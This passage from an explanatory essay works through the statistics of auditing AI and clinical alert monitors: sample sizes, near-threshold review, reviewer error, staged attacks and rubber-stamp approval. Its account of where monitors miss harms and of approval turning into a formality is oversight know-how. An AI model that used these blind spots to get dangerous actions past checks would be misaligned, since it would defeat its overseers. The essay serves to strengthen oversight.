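How useful this is depends on how common the harm is. In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 9 left 7,885 of every 10,000 encounters without an alert. If fewer than 1% of those involved sepsis, the model would have missed at most about 79 cases, compared with the 242 it caught. Finding no sepsis in a sample of 300 encounters without alerts would therefore suggest that the model catches at least three-quarters of cases. It actually missed 52, so a sample of that size would contain two missed cases on average, and none about 14% of the time.

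A clean sample of 300 actions shows almost nothing about very rare harms. Suppose eight in every 10,000 actions by a coding agent are dangerous, the rough figure from OpenAI's snapshot. Even with the monitor switched off, a random sample of 300 actions would contain no dangerous ones 79% of the time. In a million actions, a harm rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 misses, far more than the 800 dangerous actions the company expects in total.

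To show that the harm rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no harm in any of them. At five minutes a case, that would take 2,500 hours, and there could still be up to 100 misses in a million actions.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on cases just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 cases without an alert scored just below it. Reviewers check 200 of these and find four harms, which suggests about 40 misses in that group. They also check 100 of the other 98,000 cases and find none, but the harm rate among those could still be almost 3%, or about 2,900 misses. Checking close to the threshold helps show whether it should move, but it can't rule out harms in cases the model confidently scored as safe. No reasonable change to the threshold would catch those harms, so catching them requires a better model or a second kind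 of check.

The reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the harmful cases, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the harm rate is below about 2%. The organisation can measure what share they recognise by mixing known harmful cases into the sample without identifying them to the reviewers. Reviewers of a sepsis alarm also have to wait until each patient's outcome is clear.

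Staged tests are more efficient for rare harms. If a monitor catches all of 60 staged attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Real attacks may differ from staged ones, so the company should also investigate every known incident and check what score the monitor gave it. Audits, staged tests and incident reviews can each reveal misses that the others don't.

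### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring a person's approval achieves little if that person approves almost everything, as Claude Code's users did. This kind of approval step may be worse than none, because managers think somebody is checking.

A series of workshops suggests why people struggle to check every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for mistakes the AI was likely to make or concentrated on borderline grades. The study was small, the task was short, and the researchers mainly asked participants how the work felt, so the results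 can't show which approach catches the most errors.

People's time is better spent reviewing the rules and samples of cases than reviewing every decision. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, and 7.2% of them need a review, as in OpenAI's snapshot. Spending ten seconds on each of these 72,000 actions would take a person 200 hours, and they would understand few of them. Auditing 300 cases for five minutes each takes 25 hours, which leaves plenty of time to study a proposed change to the threshold. A mistake in the threshold also affects thousands of cases, so correcting it does more good than correcting a single decision.

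But approving rules can also become a formality, because a manager who receives 50 proposed threshold changes a month will probably stop reading them. The permitted range should therefore be wide enough that requests for approval are rare. Each request should include the number of alerts and misses the change is likely to add or remove, and the consequences of refusing it. The organisation can also occasionally submit a change that breaks one of its written limits, to see whether the manager notices.

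Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. More training wouldn't help a manager who lacks the power to delay a software release, or one who lacks the motivation because their bonus depends on reducing alerts.

Some decisions still need a person's approval every time. Deleting a company's only backup, for example, is rare and can't be undone, so an audit a week later would come too late.
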